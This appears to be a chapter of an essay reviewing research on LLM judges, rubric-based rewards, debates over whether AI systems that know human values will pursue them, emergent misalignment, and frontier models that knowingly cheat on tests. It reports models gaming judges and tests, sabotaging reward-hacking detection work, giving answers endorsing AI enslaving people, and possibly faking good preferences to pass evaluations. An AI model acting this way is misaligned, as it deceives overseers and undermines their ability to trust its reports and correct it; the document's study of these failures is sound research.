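Language models have since become common judges in training, and they have their own weaknesses. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) discovered the one described in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* while training a model to solve problems, with another model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, as the judge. The judge was given the question, the correct answer and the model's response, and only had to decide whether the response matched the answer. The training run soon collapsed, with responses shrinking to fewer than 30 tokens (words or word fragments). The model had stopped solving the problems and wrote only openings such as "Thought process:" or "Solution", which the judge kept marking as correct.

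They then tested a range of judges on ten empty responses of this kind, including a colon and a single blank space, across five sets of problems. The next table shows how often each judge wrongly accepted these responses, alongside its accuracy on VerifyBench, a set of ordinary answers that people had checked.

| Judge | Accuracy on ordinary answers | Empty responses accepted, average | Empty responses accepted, worst case |
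|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 95.7% | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 95.0% | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| GPT-4o | 94.2% | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 94.3% | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 92.5% | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.1% | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Master-RM-7B (retrained) | 94.5% | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Claude did worst when given a blank space as the answer to high-school mathematics problems, and GPT-4o did worst when given "Let's solve this problem step by step" as the answer to grade-school arithmetic.

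GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B perform similarly when judging ordinary answers, but Qwen accepted more than four times as many empty responses. Ordinary tests miss this difference because people and models rarely submit a blank space as an answer. In training, however, empty responses can earn more reward than honest attempts. A model that can solve 60% of arithmetic problems earns an average reward of 0.6 for honest attempts, while writing "Thought process:" and stopping earned 0.91 from Qwen2.5-72B. Once the model has tried this a few times, training will favour it.

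Asking the judge to think before answering and taking a majority vote over five attempts gave mixed results. This cut Qwen2.5-72B's average error from 51% to 5% on one set of general questions but raised it from 88% to 96% on arithmetic. Removing the question, so that the judge saw only the response and the correct answer, reduced the arithmetic error to zero. Removing the question doesn't work well for reasoning questions where the judge needs the context, and it can't work for ethics, where nobody has a correct answer to compare with.

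Retraining worked much better. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, and labeled them as wrong. They then trained new judges on these together with 160,000 ordinary examples. The new judges accepted almost none of the ten empty responses, even though none of the ten had appeared in the new examples, and they were as accurate as before on ordinary answers. So people can repair this kind of weakness once they know about it. But we can conclude little from the repair about weaknesses that nobody has noticed yet, and the researchers noticed this one only because a training run had visibly failed.

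### Rewards made from checklists

For open questions, such as requests for medical advice, developers often give the judge a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria for a particular question. The judge decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is their total weight divided by the total weight of all the criteria. Suppose a rubric for a question about chest pain gives 5 points for telling the user to get emergency help, 2 for mentioning possible causes and 1 for clear language. An answer that meets the first and last criteria gets 6/8, or 75%.

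A rubric is an explicit statement of what people want from one answer, so it is a small version of the wish that Yudkowsky thought nobody could write. The language model that judges the answer fills some of the rubric's gaps with common sense, because it can interpret a phrase like "clear language".

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models on rubrics for medicine and science, with rewards from a cheap judge, GPT-4o-mini. Every 20 steps they gave the model a different set of questions, and both the cheap judge and a stronger one from another company, which cost 20 times as much, graded the answers. On medical questions, both scores rose at first. The strong judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the cheap judge's score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the strong judge's score fell by about 22 points from its peak within 600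 steps.

Gao and colleagues found the same rise and fall for reward models. The gap between the two judges' scores could exist just because the strong judge is stricter, but a constant difference in strictness would not make its scores fall while the other judge's rise. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the strong judge's errors might also have changed as the answers did, so they examined the answers and found the model falling back on template-like writing.

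Many criteria, such as "well-organized", recur across thousands of rubrics. A model that learns to open every answer with a tidy bulleted summary can earn that credit every time, whatever the answer says. Yang and colleagues left out a random 30–50% of each rubric's criteria at every training step, so that no single trick would always earn credit. For their largest model, this raised the average score from the strong judge late in training by up to 2 points in medicine and 7 in science. It barely changed the peak score, and scores still fell afterwards. In science they fell by about 16 points, compared with 21.5 without the change.

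Random omission works less well when several criteria are nearly the same. If three criteria reward tidy structure and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three are removed only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues improved the results further by grouping similar criteria and removing each group as a unit.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the general problem by treating a judge's score as true quality plus bias plus noise. Reward hacking happens when training raises the bias while true quality stays the same or falls. The bias depends on features of the answer that a model can learn to produce, such as length, flattery or claims to be correct, whereas the model can't learn to exploit independent noise in the same way.

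*OPD Before RL* (2026), for example, describes judges that can give high scores to answers that assert they meet the requirements. These judges often gave full marks to every answer to a question, so the rubric score didn't distinguish better answers from worse ones. The remedy was to tell the judge not to reward such claims alone and to make it quote the text that satisfies each criterion about content. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes finding and repairing defects in the rubric before training starts. Both are patches, though a patch that a capable judge can interpret covers far more cases than one written for the Outcome Pump.

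### Do better judges help?

The clearest evidence comes from Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained the same model with the same rubrics and changed only the judge. They checked the results with a panel of three leading models from different companies, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. At each checkpoint, they took the criteria that the judge had just started to credit and calculated what share of that credit all three panel members rejected.

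| | Weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) | Strong judge (GPT-OSS-120B) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with panel before training, medicine | 83% | 92% |
| Agreement with panel before training, science | 76% | 92% |
| New credit the panel rejects, medicine | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| New credit the panel rejects, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

A nine-point difference in agreement on medical answers turned into a much larger difference under training. By the end, the panel considered about two-thirds of the weak judge's new medical credit wrong. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end.

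Better judges narrow the gap considerably. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but both made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions. They gave credit when an answer met only part of a requirement, implied something it should have stated, or was on roughly the right topic. "Better" here means more accurate, not larger. In Zhao's tests, Qwen models with 7 to 14 billion parameters accepted empty answers less often than those with 32 or 72 billion.

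Mahmoud and colleagues also found a possible warning sign that doesn't require a stronger judge. They measured how likely the model was to write, without seeing the rubric, the same answers it would write if given the rubric. This measure stopped improving within 100 steps of when the panel's score peaked. The researchers tested it on only four training runs, but if it works elsewhere, developers could use it to decide when to stop training.

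A more accurate judge can't make up for what a rubric omits. Even with the strong judge, models that graded by the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while models that assessed overall quality preferred the answers from before training. The trained model covered more of the rubric's points, but its answers were less accurate, less concise and less relevant. This loss resembles the deletion case in the discussion of fragile value.

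This gives Barnett's view some support. The judges that detected the decline were language models asked roughly the question he proposed, whether the result was good, and they did better without the written list than with it. But nobody had trained the model to score well with those judges. If developers used the judges' overall verdicts as the reward, training would start to favor answers that such judges overrate, and the developers would need another way to detect them.

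## Does knowing what people value make a system pursue it?

Even an infallible judge of plans would only identify the good ones. A machine might have access to such a judge, or contain one, and still choose its plans by some other standard. MIRI's writers have long treated this possibility as the larger part of the problem.

### A genie that understands

Rob Bensinger gave this position its slogan in a September 2013 essay, *The genie knows, but doesn't care*. He was answering critics such as Richard Loosemore, who argued that no machine could be both dangerous and badly confused. If a machine couldn't tell maximizing human pleasure from putting everyone on a drug drip, Loosemore thought, it would misunderstand electricity and weapons too, and would never become powerful. Bensinger agrees that a superintelligent machine would understand. His argument runs roughly as follows:

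1. A superintelligence would understand "I wish for my values to be fulfilled" better than the person who said it.
2. What it does depends on the criteria it uses to choose, and understanding a wish doesn't make the wish one of those criteria.
3. Programmers write the criteria into an early version of the machine, the "seed", before it can understand such a wish.
4. The seed improves itself by those criteria, so its later versions have no reason to swap them for what the programmers meant.
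5. The programmers therefore can't leave it to the finished machine to work out which criteria it should have started with.

Bensinger argues that programmers can't avoid specifying the right values by telling a seed AI to adopt them in place of its own once it is clever enough. That instruction has to be written as code, including a test for which values are right, and the AI will aim at whatever passes the test. Programmers who could write a reliable test would already have solved the problem of specifying the right values.

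MIRI's 2017 technical agenda draws a parallel with humans. People who learn that evolution made sex pleasurable because it led to children do not conclude that contraception is abhorrent. They understand the process that shaped them but feel no obligation to it.

The third step is now the least convincing, because engineers can give such an instruction in ordinary words, as Anthropic does in Claude's constitution. Some critics add that Bensinger's essay assumes hand-coded goals, which language models don't have. Barnett also points out that the genie in the essay cares a great deal about its goal and ignores only what its programmers meant by it. That reading seems fair, and it makes the essay partly about writing down the wrong goal. None of these objections undermines the second step.

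### Reality corrects beliefs

In his 2023 reply to Barnett, Yudkowsky argues that the complexity of human values matters even if a machine can predict people's judgements perfectly. Nobody, he says, has a reliable way to put a chosen thing into a machine's preferences, as opposed to its predictions. The attempt would be unreliable even for a single bit, and because human values are complicated, people must use the same unreliable method to put in something large and intricate.

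He compares progress in prediction to making smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. The bearings might well be part of the finished machine, if anyone could build one, but they are no reason to expect it soon. He concedes that MIRI didn't foresee GPT-4, and that its older texts therefore don't always explicitly distinguish predicting a preference from having it.

The complexity of human values could multiply the difficulty of instilling them. If engineers could instil each component with 99% reliability, and each success were independent of the others, they would get all of a thousand components right about once in 23,000 attempts. The odds are this low almost entirely because of the independence assumption. If a machine learned kindness, honesty and fairness as parts of a single concept of good conduct, it might acquire them together.

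Yudkowsky thinks beliefs differ from goals because observations can correct them. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of difficulties, he writes that "reality hits back" at wrong predictions. If a model overestimates the strength of a bridge, the bridge's collapse is evidence of the mistake. But if a machine's goal is slightly wrong and still leads to good behaviour in every training case, training provides no such evidence.

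Yudkowsky also expects a machine's ability to learn facts to carry over to new problems better than its moral judgment does. In his reference article on complexity of value, he argues that sound reasoning has a fairly simple core, which is to prefer simple hypotheses that fit the evidence. Natural selection favoured people who could find fruit trees and recognize poisonous snakes, and their descendants used the same abilities to work out how planets move. He sees no such core in ethics, and cites the philosopher William Frankena's list of things people value for their own sake, which includes life, knowledge, friendship, justice, adventure and a good reputation. A machine that handles three moral problems well may fail a fourth that depends on a value the others didn't involve. He would be suspicious even of a machine that kept getting new moral problems right, since it might have learned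 to give whatever answers make its programmers trust it.

One critic replied to Bensinger that training penalizes bad preferences as well as factual errors. If half of a model's training examples reward good conduct, it loses as much reward by behaving badly as by getting facts wrong. A model that has learned never to lie will lose reward when it tells a murderer where his victim is hiding, so it will learn the exception. Training examples can therefore put pressure on a machine with half of human values to acquire the rest, although Bensinger had said it would be under no such pressure.

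This is right about behaviour that the examples cover. Bensinger's answer concerned a machine whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi, and which predicts that behaving as its programmers want will help it do so. It passes every test that a machine with the intended goal would. If the intended goal was twice as likely as a faked one before testing, and both kinds of machine would pass a thousand tests equally often, then it is still only twice as likely after the machine passes them.

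After training ends, a machine that acts on a false belief also tends to run into trouble itself, whether or not anyone is watching, while a bad preference mostly causes trouble for other people. To correct the preference, those people have to notice the harm, trace it to the machine and still be able to change the machine.

### How long is the pointer?

If a machine's model of the world already includes a good concept of human values, training might only have to connect its goals to that concept. Kolmogorov complexity has a conditional version that makes this precise. Let V be a function that scores outcomes as people would, and M the model of the world that the machine has already learned. K(V) is the length of the shortest program that computes V from nothing, and K(V | M) is the length of the shortest program that computes V with free use of M. The two are related by:

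K(V) ≤ K(M) + K(V | M) + a constant

This holds because one way to compute V is to build M and then extract V from it. So if M is large, K(V) can be large even when K(V | M) is tiny. Suppose K(V) is 30,000 bits, in line with Yudkowsky's guess of a few tens of thousands. If M contains a million concepts and one of them is V, a pointer to V needs only about 20 bits, because 2^20 is about a million. Human values would still be as complex as Yudkowsky guesses, but training would have to supply about 20 bits instead of 30,000.

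A participant in the 2023 discussion accepted this but argued that a better model of the world makes every goal easier to point to, not just human values. The length of the pointer to human values therefore matters only relative to the pointers to other goals that would do equally well in training.

Suppose the rival is A, "what the raters approve of", and the probability that training produces a goal is proportional to 2^−L, where L is the length of the goal's pointer in bits. If V's pointer takes 40 bits and A's takes 35, A is 2^5 = 32 times as likely as V. If a better model shortens the pointers to 20 and 15 bits, A is still 32 times as likely.

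A may also fit the training data better. Human raters make regular, predictable mistakes, and according to MIRI's list, the best explanation of their ratings has to include those mistakes. Suppose that in one comparison in 100, the raters make a mistake to which A assigns 90% probability and V assigns 10%. Each such comparison multiplies the odds in favour of A by nine, or about 3.2 bits. If the pointer to V were 20 bits shorter, seven such comparisons would cancel that advantage, and about seven would occur in 700 comparisons.

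Another rival is the machine that behaves well for ulterior reasons. It comes in many versions, because almost any long-term goal could give it such reasons. If 1,024 such goals each had a 25-bit pointer and V had a 20-bit pointer, the goals would together be 32 times as likely as V.

All of these calculations use invented numbers and assume that training selects goals by the length of their pointers, which nobody has shown. A short program can be very hard for gradient-based training to find, and the order in which a model learns things may matter more than length. The calculations therefore can't predict failure, but they do show that an argument for optimism needs a reason to expect the model to pursue what people value, as well as evidence that it has the concept.

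### Alignment by default

In *Alignment By Default* (2020), John Wentworth estimated about a 10% chance that ordinary deep learning would produce a machine with human values without any special technique.

The first half is whether a system trained only to predict will represent human values in a form that is easy to pick out. Prediction alone doesn't guarantee this. A perfect simulation of every molecule in a forest contains all the information about its trees, but nothing in it corresponds simply to "tree". Real neural networks, however, often have a single neuron, or a simple combination of a few, that responds to trees.

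Wentworth's explanation is that "tree" is a natural abstraction, a summary of the information about an object that matters far away from it. The position of each molecule in an oak makes no predictable difference a mile away, because random air movements obscure its effects. A system with limited capacity benefits from keeping the summary and discarding the rest. He thinks "human" is also a natural abstraction, and that people have values in roughly the way trees have branching patterns. He gave a 70% chance that a broad class of predictive systems, including neural networks, would end up with a simple embedding of human values.

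The second half is whether further training will use the system's concept of human values. Any data on what people want is only a proxy for their values. Wentworth hopes the data will be noisy enough that a system that already has a simple concept of human values could score well by using it, and would never learn that it could score slightly better by modelling the raters. In his words, it would use human values "as a proxy for our proxy". The data has to be accurate enough to pick out human values but too noisy for the system to learn how people collected it, and he warns that there may be no level of quality that meets both conditions. He gave this half a 10–20% chance if the first half succeeds, which makes 7–14% for the two together.

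In the pointer example, Wentworth's scheme would work only under narrow conditions. Seven predictable mistakes by the raters were enough to favour A over V, so the scheme would benefit from random noise but fail if the raters were consistently biased. Wentworth thought the most likely failure was that people would select a system, by trial and error, because it looked as if it worked.

One reader objected that a good predictor would also have concepts of what various groups say about values, and that these would match the data better than the values themselves. Wentworth replied that he expected the scheme to fail for exactly this reason. His confidence that the things people care about are natural abstractions later rose to 85% or more, but he said he was less sure about values themselves.

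Yudkowsky has softened a little on how alien an AI's concepts would be. In 2022, MIRI's list described an AI's thoughts as utterly alien. In a later exchange with Wentworth, Yudkowsky said it wouldn't surprise him to find distinct thoughts about electrons in an AI. He expects AI and human concepts to overlap less when they depend on how the thinker works, as "easy to understand" does, because an AI may have nothing that corresponds to human effort. He puts human values in this group. One reply in the same discussion was that anything trying to predict people needs human concepts, whether or not it uses them for itself. Similarly, a teacher can better predict pupils' wrong answers if she knows the right one.

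Experiments give some support to the idea that AI models and people share concepts, at least for objects. *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (Du et al., 2025) collected 4.7 million judgements from AI models about which of three objects was the odd one out, using 1,854 everyday objects. The judgements could be summarized with 66 dimensions, most of which people could interpret, such as whether something is an animal or a food. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani et al., 2025) found that language models sort things into broadly the same categories as people do, but capture finer distinctions poorly, such as a robin being a more typical bird than a penguin. That could be a serious gap for values, where unusual cases matter most. Neither study tested whether models and people share a concept of a good life.

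### Training that changed more than it was meant to

In Wentworth's picture, training can change a system's behaviour by connecting that behaviour to a concept the system already has. The best evidence for something like this comes from an experiment that made a model worse. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of an assistant answering coding requests with insecure code without telling the user. The examples contained nothing about ethics or politics. The researchers then asked the model open questions, such as what it would do if it ruled the world.

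GPT-4o fine-tuned on insecure code gave misaligned answers to eight selected questions about 20% of the time, such as praising tyrants, giving harmful advice or saying that AIs should enslave people. The original GPT-4o never did so on these questions. In a control experiment, another model was trained on the same insecure code, but the user had asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. That model's other answers stayed normal, so the broad change depended on what writing the code implied about the assistant.

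Yudkowsky said on social media that he wouldn't have predicted this, and that it was "possibly" the best AI news of 2025 so far. He reasoned that good things seemed to have become tangled together inside the model, so that training it to write bad code also made it worse in other respects. If so, training might also improve a model in many respects at once. This counts against the assumption that engineers must instil each component of human values separately. It is only mildly good news, because the same connection lets a small flaw in the training data do broad damage.

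Researchers at OpenAI later studied what changes inside the model. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), they found internal features that correspond to kinds of character, including one associated with toxic characters, and showed that these features strongly affect whether a fine-tuned model gives misaligned answers. Fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore good behaviour. A natural interpretation is that a model trained on human writing can already imitate villains, and that fine-tuning on insecure code makes it more likely to answer as one.

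The damage is uneven, though, and partly predictable. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that they could use a model's internal activity on a question before the narrow fine-tuning to predict how aligned its answer would be afterwards. The fine-tuning also shifted the model's internal activity in moderately to highly similar ways on the training examples and on the unrelated questions. They tried different learning schedules to see whether a model could learn the narrow task equally well without the broad damage, and found no strong example. This suggests that the broad change is an easy solution for training to find, though there may be a better one that they missed.

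An experiment in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) suggests that no single setting controls whether a model is "good". The experimenters fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice, then tried to repair it by steering, which means adding a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity as it writes. They took the pattern for honesty from the model before fine-tuning and tested two ways of applying it.

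| Llama-3.3-70B | Misaligned answers | Mean alignment score | Honesty score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0% | 98.7 | 56.3% |
| After fine-tuning on risky advice | 40.7% | 45.2 | 46.2% |
| Steered towards honesty, method 1 | 24.2% | 60.9 | 79.4% |
| Steered towards honesty, method 2 | 20.8% | 60.6 | 74.6% |

Steering made the damaged model more honest than the original, so the old pattern for honesty still worked. But even the better method removed only about half of the misaligned answers. Honesty and general good conduct are therefore only loosely connected in this model.

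These experiments show that training can shift a broad disposition to behave well or badly, but not that the disposition amounts to caring about anything. A model that plays a villain in 20% of its answers and a helpful assistant in the rest doesn't look much like an agent with a fixed goal, good or bad.

### Models that know they are cheating

Reward hacking is a more direct test of whether knowledge is enough, because people can ask a model what its users wanted and compare the answer with what it did. METR, a research organization that measures what AI models can do, described cases of this in its June 2025 report *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*. Several leading models had gotten impossibly high scores on METR's programming and research tasks by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of solving the problem.

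OpenAI's o3 cheated in about 30% of its attempts at one set of AI research tasks, but in only 0.7% of its attempts at a larger and more general set. METR thought the rates differed probably because models could see how the research tasks were scored. After one case of cheating, METR asked o3 ten times whether its behaviour had followed the user's intentions, and it answered "no" every time.

So o3 could classify the behaviour correctly but still engaged in it. This is strong evidence that a model can know what people want without doing it. It is weaker evidence about o3's reasoning during the task, because asking a model about an action afterwards draws its attention to a question it may not have considered before.

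Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) designed *ImpossibleBench* to measure how often models cheat on programming tasks. They altered the tests to contradict the written instructions. A program could pass only by violating the instructions, so every pass was a sign of cheating. GPT-5 passed 76% of the impossible tasks on one version of the benchmark. On a set of short programming problems, firmly telling GPT-5 to stop and report a faulty test cut its cheating rate from more than 85% to about 1%.

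By June 2026 cheating was affecting basic measurements. METR reports a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. It found that the figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how it scored cheating. As an invented example, suppose a model solves 50% of eight-hour tasks honestly, cheats on 20% and fails the other 30%. Its success rate is 70% if METR counts cheating as success, 50% if METR counts it as failure, and 62.5% if METR leaves those attempts out, so each choice gives a different time horizon.

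In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Anthropic researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real training tasks that they knew were open to cheating. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. At about the same point in training, it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. It cooperated with malicious users and reasoned about harmful goals. When asked to work on software for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts.

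Ordinary RLHF on chat conversations made this model behave well in chat, but much of the misbehaviour persisted when it worked as an agent. This fits Yudkowsky's worry that training corrects a preference only where somebody tests it. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in these tasks worked far better. It still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. As with Betley's security class, the same actions affected the model's general behaviour differently when the context made them permissible.

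### Why do they do it?

The mildest explanation for the cheating is that the instructions were unclear. Someone told to get the highest possible score might reasonably take this literally, and programmers do sometimes write code just to satisfy a test. The fall from more than 85% to 1% in *ImpossibleBench* shows that unclear instructions explain much of the cheating on those problems. They explain o3's behavior less well, because o3 said that its users didn't want what it had done. On one of METR's tasks, it also kept cheating in most attempts even when told to solve the problem in the intended way.

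Training that rewarded the exploit explains more. Reinforcement learning strengthens an exploit once a model finds it, whatever the model knows about its users' wishes, as happened with the judges that accepted blank answers. Anthropic's experiment shows that this is enough to produce the behaviour. It would also explain why o3 cheated most where it could see the scoring. Outsiders can't confirm this explanation for o3 or GPT-5 because OpenAI hasn't published their training tasks.

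Bensinger would explain this by saying that the models know what people want but don't care. The account from training is compatible with his explanation, since it describes how a model could come not to care. But "don't care" is too strong for a model that nearly stops cheating when someone firmly asks it to. Such a model seems to give some weight to what people want, but often more to passing the test.

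The right fix depends on the explanation. Clearer instructions help if the model misread the task. If training rewarded cheating, developers can fix the scoring or tell the model which exploits they permit, but only if they know about the flaws. A model that only pretended to have good preferences would be much harder to detect, because its behavior would improve after either fix and it would pass the same tests as a model whose preferences had really changed.
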